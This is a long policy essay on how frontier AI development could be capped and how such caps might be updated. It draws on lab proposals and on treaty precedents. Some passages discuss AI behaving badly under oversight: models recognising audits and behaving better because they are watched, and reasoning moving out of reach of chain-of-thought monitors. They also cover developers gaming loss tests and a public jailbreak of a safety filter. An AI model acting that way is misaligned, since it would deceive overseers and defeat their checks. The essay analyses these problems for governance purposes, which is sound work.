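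In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts data, as a shared measure. He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a program to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. If so, loss should reveal growth in general ability even when nobody has devised a test for the new skills. A lab can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it gives an earlier warning than any test of a finished model.

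OpenAI published the loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward on a sample of its private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. An unreleased model from November has reached 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

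Pretraining loss has abruptly begun to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about 17 months at the old pace and about two and a half months at the new one. Negotiators who had used the first three years of data to set a limit and a review date would have greatly overestimated how long the limit would stay out of reach.

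### Common limits and a milestone

Pachocki proposes that developers commit to not crossing "common limits" on loss and other measurements until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The industry would agree on one limit and its milestone, then on further limits. Davidmanheim (2026) criticised the details in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, though OpenAI staff had already responded on social media that this was not yet a specific proposal.

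He concedes the four drawbacks listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). One is that labs' figures are hard to compare, mostly because labs cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one lab cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their models score 0.90 and 0.72 per token, and the second seems far more advanced. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could quite easily put together a shared test.

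Loss is also not tied to evaluations that anyone could act on. A government cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can break into a power grid. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, so the parties cannot tell how much improvement remains. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried by these two problems, because they see enough reasons to slow down now without knowing what happens at each level of loss.

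Pachocki's remaining concession is that loss takes no account of advances outside pretraining. Kaplan's reply concentrates on that.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The table shows his main evidence, as 机器之心 reports it. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company.

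| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised OpenAI's score by 22 points with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

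Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The similar losses are strong evidence against using loss alone, though they come from a period when pretraining had stalled. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, the score mostly rises as loss falls. Fable 5.1 has a loss of 0.248 and a score of 174.6, Fable 5.2 has 0.237 and 179.4, and the strongest internal model has 0.225 and 186.3.

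Developers have changed their emphasis at least twice in a few years. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that AI laws assumed bigger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. Lawmakers who responded by monitoring only reinforcement learning would have missed much of what happened in 2026.

### Making a model look worse

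Labs normally want a low loss and worry that a model has memorised the test. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation with the team that built that model, reports that OpenAI staff trust their own code as a test because they know it has not leaked. A cap would reverse the usual incentive. A developer would want a high loss on the official test and a capable model everywhere else, so if it knew what was in the test, it could train its model to do badly on just that text. A third party would therefore have to keep the test secret from every developer whose models it tests.

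Kaplan thinks this kind of gaming would hardly hurt a lab commercially, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A lab could change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of training, or add a second training objective, and finish with a worse loss but an equally good product. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

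Auditors would catch that, because they could read the training code and data, or train the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. A company with an honest research reason for predicting several tokens at once, or for changing its tokens, would be harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues think it may be unclear in such cases what counts as gaming.

### Would a cap push developers somewhere worse?

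Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would lead labs to put smaller models through heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments. If one of them rewards the wrong behavior, intense training magnifies the fault. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

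Kaplan also compares four Claude models that entered the later training stages together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fall as the pretrained model gets larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for recognising that it was in a test, so its good behaviour may be partly a response to the audit. Four models from one company are also weak evidence for a policy, especially since the company wants to keep building larger models.

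OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but answers that the monitors can use stronger models too. The choice between limiting pretraining and limiting reinforcement learning depends heavily on which danger grows faster, and neither company has shown which does.

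The shift to reinforcement learning would probably take time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that scaling up the later stages of training takes many experiments and high-quality data, particularly on large new models. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), summarising Kaplan's argument, notes that a cap would also give labs time to look for better training methods.

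### How much would a loss limit slow things down?

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers the only direct estimate so far of how fast models improve at a fixed loss. Vladimir Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured their loss in a way that does not depend on tokens, and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a cap on loss could at most about halve the pace.

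Ivanov stresses that the result may not carry over to closed models, or to a world with a cap. The second caveat is more serious, because developers under a cap would move money and people into whatever remained legal. Even at 6.9 points a year, models could gain about 21 points over three years under a loss limit, which is close to the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index.

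Larsen and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, consider a simple version of a loss limit, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, but less good than other proposals. Their main concern is overhang, which is progress that researchers have made but are not yet allowed to use. Labs would keep finding better algorithms under the limit. A thief could steal these algorithms, and a company could use them to catch up quickly with the old trend if the limit were lifted or the company broke it. On Ivanov's figures, a year under the limit would hold back about 6 points, and one new pretraining run might recover most of them.

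They point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that a delay is still worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. They would be much more enthusiastic if the limit also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. They also think it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit would come too late to prevent that.

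Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, goes further and calls it fundamentally mistaken to restrict which models a lab may create. He would cap the compute used for AI research or, as a second choice, require a delay before deployment. He worries about the same overhang, especially the possibility that China steals the unused algorithms and the pause suddenly ends.

### Capability tests

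A capability index measures the combined effect of pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it works better when training methods change. A limit based on one would have stopped o3 before GPT-4.5. Kaplan also argues that an index is harder to game, because a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie. That argument is weaker for models a company never sells, since it could test an internal model with little computing power and then use it with much more.

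Differences in test conditions already make published scores harder to compare. Kaplan's charts show OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI model in its public one. An agreement would have to specify the tools, time and computing power each model gets during testing.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0). If a treaty had set a limit of 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether either model exceeded it. The frontier rises by about 16.6 points a year on this index, so each interval covers roughly five or six months of progress.

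Lorica observes that many benchmarks have also become obsolete, while loss has remained a useful measure. Under a capability limit, the parties would need to keep replacing old tests with harder ones, and each replacement could change the scores of models they had already classified. A capability limit also does little to stop a lab from making a dangerous model, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

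### Limits that move with the frontier

Parties who can't agree on a number could set the limit relative to the best current models. This is the closest AI equivalent to a proportional share of a river's water. It doesn't go out of date as a fixed figure does, but by itself it never stops growth.

Suppose a rule barred any new model from scoring more than 5 points above the best model already in public use. Each release would raise the ceiling for the next, so six releases in a year could raise it by 30 points, nearly twice the current rate. A developer could get around the limit by releasing models more often.

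Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a relative rule that works better. After training a model that advances the frontier, a lab should wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. His September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports. In a sequel on November 30, he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights from theft.

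The faster progress is, the more the wait slows it. If a lab needs 60 days to build each generation and then waits 30 before the new model can help with the next, it works at two-thirds of its old speed. If AI shortens the building time to 10 days, the same wait cuts the lab to a quarter of the speed it would have without the wait. These are the largest slowdowns the wait could cause, since research can continue with the previous model in the meantime. The wait also doesn't limit how much better each generation is, so capability would still grow without end. But negotiators would not have to forecast the pace of progress to choose the number of days, which is an advantage over the other candidates.

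### Measuring who does the research

Some of the danger comes from how fast AI feeds back into AI research, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure directly. It covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley describes the concern as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" by deciding things such as which research direction to pursue.

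These measures should survive a change of training method because they don't depend on how the models work, but they are easier to manipulate. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agreement limited that ratio to 3, a company could comply without slowing down, either by hiring more people or by changing what it counts as a workday.

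Outsiders also cannot see the figures without the company's help. METR, for instance, could not publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic. The parties might also interpret the same figures differently. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes still in use, points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, in which case AI-led research explains less of the speed-up than METR believes. The parties would have to settle that argument if their agreement limited "acceleration due to AI", but not if it limited acceleration from any cause.

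### Waiting for a safety milestone

Pachocki's proposal limits capability and sets a condition for exceeding the limit. The condition concerns whether people can control the model, which a capability number doesn't measure. For example, a model with a loss of 0.70 might be acceptable with excellent monitoring but reckless with today's monitoring.

The milestone is hard to define. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean a tool that catches nearly every attempt at deception, or any new monitoring tool, however unreliable. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether the milestone had been met. A company that has spent billions on its next model would be a poor judge. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If so, a strict milestone might amount to a permanent ban, and the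 parties would be tempted to replace it with a lenient one.

A milestone can also stop being valid after it is met. Pachocki himself expects current auditing methods to get worse as loss falls, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. A monitor that works on a model with a loss of 0.73 may fail on one with a loss of 0.69. Each new limit would therefore require developers to demonstrate again that their safeguards work on the models it allows, including safeguards that passed last time.

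### Using several measures at once

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside each lab would verify the results. The case for combining measures is that their weaknesses differ.

| Yardstick | Tracks danger? | Can rivals check it? | How could a developer game it? | Survives a change of method? |
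|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Less each year | Yes, by monitoring chips | Use more efficient methods | No |
| Pretraining loss | In part | With access to models and training data | Worsen the score at little cost | No |
| Capability index | Better, but only after training | With access to finished models | Hold back the model in tests | Mostly |
| Distance from the frontier | Only relative to rivals | As well as the underlying measure | Release more often | Mostly |
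| AI's share of research | Yes, for runaway progress | Only from inside the company | Redefine what counts | Yes |
| Safety milestone | Yes, if the test is sound | With shared evidence | Find a lenient judge | Only with repeated testing |

An index that combines several measures would still capture a developer that switched from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Similarly, the Colorado River water that reaches Mexico has to stay within a limit on salt as well as meet a required volume.

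The parties would have to agree in advance on what happens when a model crosses one limit but not another. For example, suppose the agreement sets a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145. Of the OpenAI models in Kaplan's table, GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit and o3 crosses only the index limit. A rule that stops any model crossing either limit would stop both of these models, while a rule that requires crossing both limits would stop neither. A company that wanted a weak agreement could therefore accept every proposed measure but insist that a model be stopped only if it crosses all the limits.

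The stricter rule has a drawback too, because it produces more false alarms. If each of four measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Real errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but developers would still face more halts and have more reason to ask for exceptions. Combining the measures into one weighted score would reduce the false alarms, but the parties would argue over the weights, since each could work out beforehand which weights would stop its rival first.

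Most of these measures also require far more access than counting chips does. Companies in one country may accept an evaluator who reads their training code, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to embedded evaluators. It is hard to imagine the United States and China doing the same, since the training code and data contain the algorithms each most wants to keep from the other. An agreement between companies could reasonably use loss and test scores now, but a treaty between those two governments would probably have to limit chips and their use, and that limit would need frequent revision.

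## How can terms be updated without renegotiating the whole agreement?

Governments usually amend a treaty by negotiating new text, which each of them must then ratify. This often takes years, and the amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it. A limit on AI could lose most of its effect in that time. Some agreements therefore let the parties change certain terms through a faster procedure, and the rules of that procedure determine who can force a change and who can block one.

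### Tightening the ozone limits by vote

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties tighten the treaty's limits on those substances without ratifying each change. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The change binds every party six months after the formal notice goes out, including any that voted against it.

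The original rule required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the big industrial users. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that requirement with the two separate majorities. This gave developing countries as a group the power to block a change, although they used much less of the chemicals.

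UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The 1987 text would have halved industrial countries' use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. After the first two rounds of adjustments, those countries had to stop using CFCs almost entirely by 1996. The parties have made every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows how a powerful government would react to losing a vote on one.

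The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) reports that the parties adopted one set of adjustments on December 7, 1995, and that most of it took effect eight months later, on August 5, 1996. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the process takes at least fourteen months. That was fast enough for refrigerators but may be too slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, a fixed compute cap would allow about 15 times as much effective compute after fourteen months.

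Article 2(9) covers only chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. To add a new one, the parties must amend the Protocol, and the amendment binds only governments that ratify it. The parties used both procedures at one meeting in 1997, according to a United Nations notice. The distinction makes political sense because a government that has agreed to phase out one chemical has not agreed to let other countries regulate the rest of its industry.

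But manufacturers replaced the banned chemicals with others, including HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The parties agreed to an amendment limiting HFCs in October 2016, and the United States ratified it only in 2022. AI developers can likewise switch to a training method that an agreement doesn't cover. A quick vote to change the size of a limit would not solve this problem unless it could also extend the limit to new methods.

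The parties can also vote to change the weights that convert each chemical into a common unit of ozone damage. An AI agreement could use the same method for a capability index, so that replacing an obsolete test would not require a new treaty.

### Changing the list of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in general, and three schedules in an annex list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Amending the main text requires a conference at which no state votes against the change, followed by ratification. Changing the schedules is easier. If the 41-state Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice of its approval. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference, where a two-thirds majority can adopt it if consensus fails.

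The parties did not change the schedules for more than 22 years after the Convention took effect in 1997. In the early 1990s, a Russian chemist had revealed the existence of nerve agents called Novichoks, but governments were reluctant to publish details that might help someone make them. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of these agents, and Russia made a rival proposal. The conference adopted revised versions of both by consensus in November 2019, and the new entries took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

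The delay did less harm than it might have, because the general ban had covered Novichoks all along. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon under the Convention if someone makes it for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it is on a schedule. The outdated schedules affected only declarations and routine inspections. An AI agreement could likewise put a broad prohibition in the main text and the technical details in an annex. This would work less well if the parties could not tell a prohibited model from a permitted one without the annex.

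### A European power still waiting to be used

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, a regulation it writes under powers the Act gives it. The new figure becomes law unless the European Parliament or the EU's governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the change, and the governments need a qualified majority.

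As of July 27, 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

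Article 51 doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch dangerous models. More efficient hardware lets more developers reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading developers. Both trends are under way, so the Commission would have to decide what the threshold is for, and either decision would draw objections.

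Legislators changed other parts of the Act by passing a new law, the "omnibus", which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Its changes were in the official text by July 2026. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

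The supposedly slow procedure produced a result before the quick one. A likely reason is that the high-risk rules would have started to apply in August 2026 unless legislators acted, and businesses were lobbying against that. No deadline forced a decision about the threshold.

The European Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, relying partly on alerts from a scientific panel. The panel held only its second regular meeting on November 23, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

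California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, including the compute threshold. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the review works. The department cannot change the threshold itself, because both houses would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation, and by then the threshold might need another change.

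### Limits that loosen when an outsider exceeds them

The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in London in March 1936 included what became known as escalator clauses, which loosened its limits if a country outside the treaty refused to follow them. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, and the other governments did not want to be bound by limits that Japan ignored.

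A party benefits from an automatic change only if its plans are flexible enough to use it. The treaty limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose without further negotiation. The United States switched its new battleships to 16-inch guns, but Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns to avoid delaying its own ships and could not switch in time.

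The other clause let a party exceed the treaty's limits, including the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, if a country outside the treaty did so first. The parties had to notify one another and consult, and each could then depart from the limits only as far as necessary. This clause was harder to apply because Japan kept its plans secret. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger ships, and it declined to answer. They took the refusal as sufficient grounds, gave notice at the end of March, and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons on June 30. By then Japan had spent almost eight months building the *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns.

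The escalator clauses kept the three parties from being trapped at a disadvantage, as their drafters intended, but did nothing to restrain Japan. An AI agreement between the United States and China could include a similar clause in case a third country's developers passed the limit, and this might make the agreement easier to sign. The parties would need to define in advance what evidence is enough to invoke the clause, since a secret AI project would be harder to detect than a battleship. They would also need something the 1936 treaty lacked, a way to restore the old limit if the outsider later stopped exceeding it.

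### Expiry and renewal

An expiry date forces the parties to reconsider all the terms at once. START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, was to last 15 years, with possible five-year extensions. New START, signed in 2010, was to last ten years, with an extension of no more than five. The United States and Russia agreed to the full five years in early 2021, just before the deadline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

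A quick extension can save a treaty when the parties have run out of time, but it lasts only as long as the text allows and keeps the old terms in place. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended limits written for the weapons of 2010, which was reasonable because nuclear arsenals change slowly. An AI agreement extended for five years would probably also need new numerical limits.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had a more cautious rule, under which it would continue after 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice, so inaction preserved the limits. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for all parties two years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, went further by ruling out immediate expiry after its first 25 years. A majority of the parties could extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they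 extended it indefinitely. That removed the risk of a lapse, but countries without nuclear weapons could no longer withhold renewal to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

### How the United States kept raising its limit on computers

US controls on computer exports are probably the closest precedent for a compute threshold. For decades, the government tried to define dangerous machines by their speed while ordinary machines kept getting faster. From 1991 it measured speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). It defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 MTOPS, then raised the threshold to 1,500 within three years.

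In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four groups for computer exports. The third group included China, Russia, India and about 50 others. In 1997 Congress required American companies to notify the government before selling a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to any country in the third group. The president could raise that level, but had to report to Congress and wait 180 days.

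| Increase announced | Notification level (MTOPS) | Compared with the level before |
|---|---|---|
| Set by law in 1997 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3× |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

In 1999, Apple advertised that the government classed one of its desktop computers as a weapon. The level rose 95-fold in two and a half years. The first increase took effect in late January 2000, and the administration announced the next one on February 1, so the government considered the new figure outdated almost as soon as it applied. Congress then shortened the waiting period to 60 days.

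The unit was also failing, because a buyer could connect many ordinary computers, each below the limit, and get the performance of a restricted one. Congress's audit office concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, partly for this reason. Raising the limit could not fix the problem, but the government kept the unit for another five years.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure the United States had negotiated with other exporting countries. It counts only high-precision calculations, then multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which were typical of specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for ordinary processors. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. At a trillion operations a second, a vector machine therefore scored 0.9 and exceeded the limit, while an ordinary machine scored only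 0.3. The weighting separated the machines officials worried about from those any office could buy. Even so, the limit rose again, to 29 trillion by 2018.

The government has changed units more quickly for AI chips. Its October 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese buyers versions with slower connections. A year later the government dropped the test of connection speed and relied on a chip's processing power, both in total and per unit of area. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) infer that the new definition covered the relevant chips, because buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling.

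This history suggests that updates can be quick, since one government could revise the MTOPS limit several times in two years and, with more effort, replace the unit. But every change to the limit loosened it, which exporters wanted, and officials could defend each one by noting that foreign buyers could already get similar machines. A compute cap meant to hold AI capability steady would have to fall, against the wishes of the companies it restricts, and the export controls offer no evidence that a government would lower a limit every year.

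### Thirty days to change a threshold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a much faster procedure. A technical body would monitor AI progress and test the models that developers train within the limits. If its director-general thinks waiting would pose a security risk, they can immediately change the compute thresholds, the number of chips allowed outside monitored facilities, and the boundaries of banned research. To last longer than thirty days, the change needs the approval of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either country can veto it.

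Suppose a new training method makes 10²⁴ FLOP far more dangerous than before, and the director-general lowers the cap to 10²³. If China or the United States objects, the cap returns to 10²⁴ on day 31. Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits, but this only prevents deliberate changes. The cap also effectively loosens as algorithms improve, so a government that wants a weaker agreement can get one by vetoing each reduction.

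The draft handles individual training runs more strictly. Training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side can block a run. Developers may also use only techniques on an approved list for these runs. They cannot use a new method until the technical body adds it to the list, whereas the Montreal Protocol does not restrict a new chemical until governments ratify an amendment. The list deals well with developers who switch methods, but the body would need enough experts to review new techniques quickly, and the list does not apply to runs below 10²² FLOP.

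More fundamental changes to the draft treaty would need the consent of every Council member but not of the other parties, which could only make recommendations. This limits how many countries can veto a change, but it may deter countries outside the Council from joining, since they would be bound by amendments they had no vote on. The Council would hold a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter.

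### Rules that expire inside a chip

Aarne and Petrie consider whether hardware could keep an agreement up to date. They describe AI chips fitted with an extra processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to others what the chip is doing or block computations that break agreed rules. No such system is ready for use between rival states, but their analysis of how to update the rules is still useful because it covers many ways negotiators could get stuck.

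They argue against permanent limits because nobody can predict which AI risks will prove serious or what will reduce them. Governments might tighten the limit on unprotected chips if small clusters turned out to be more dangerous than expected, or loosen it if oversight worked well. They also think governing only the most capable models at any given time is enough, because developers with more computing power can build defences against other people's weaker models. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where better models can find and repair flaws, but much less reassuring if the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building a model that people cannot control.

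In their basic design, a few major states or blocs must all sign any new rules cryptographically before the chips accept them. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and a chip with expired rules locks. This forces everyone to install updates, but it also lets any one government shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. That government could demand almost anything in exchange for its signature. A government that had secretly found a way around the lock would have even more leverage, because its own chips would keep working.

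Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the signatories extend the old rules while talks continue. This reduces the threat from a single holdout, but with only three signatories, two could still threaten the third. If any one signatory could grant an extension instead, a government could publicly sign stricter new rules, then secretly extend the old ones and use them in its own data centres.

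Chips could also fall back on a basic set of rules instead of locking. These rules would always let small clusters run anything and might let larger ones run models already confirmed as safe. A failed negotiation would then stop frontier development but leave hospitals and businesses with the AI they already use. Governments could tolerate that for months, which would make a strict fallback far more credible. However, Aarne and Petrie expect such rules to be very hard to implement in early versions of the hardware.

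They also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Chip owners would not have to fear new restrictions, so they might accept the system more readily. But the signatories would have to start with rules strict enough to handle dangers they had not yet discovered.

### Finke's proposal for ending a limit

Most of these procedures change a limit without specifying when the parties no longer need it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None specified criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt with states that want to leave before then.

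Finke compares several possible relaxation conditions, which loosen a limit once they are met. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it is a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the time preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's defences would be a better indicator but is harder to judge. An absence of AI-related accidents is weak evidence of safety, because stronger models may be dangerous in ways that existing ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

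One of Finke's examples shows that a technical test can easily mislead. Developers had built a system to stop a model from giving harmful answers, and testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat it. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Relaxing an agreement's limit after the first test would have been too early.

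Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the limits in an agreement, so Finke recommends postponing the task. The parties would limit training compute for five years and use that time to set up a new organisation, which would propose the conditions. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. The parties themselves would have to accept the conditions, because some governments will be more worried than others and might not trust the organisation to decide for them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

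Having the limit in place while experts work on the conditions is sensible. But extending it in year five requires agreement, so a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and let the limit end. That government would have little reason to cooperate with the new organisation in the meantime. Finke mentions letting a subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would weaken a lone holdout unless it were the United States or China. A safer version would keep the limit in force until the parties agreed on conditions, though fewer governments might sign it.

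Finke would also allow a party to withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at once would be free to respond when the centre opened. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

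By contrast, Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. This protects the other countries much more, but a country determined to leave would be unlikely to give up its most valuable computers first. A four-month notice period is easier to accept and would probably give the remaining countries enough time to restart their own programmes, but not to prevent a race.

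### Who gains if nobody agrees?

The default rule, which applies when the parties can't agree on an update, often matters more than the voting rule. This is because a party that prefers the default to any likely compromise can wait, like the Upper Basin states on the Colorado.

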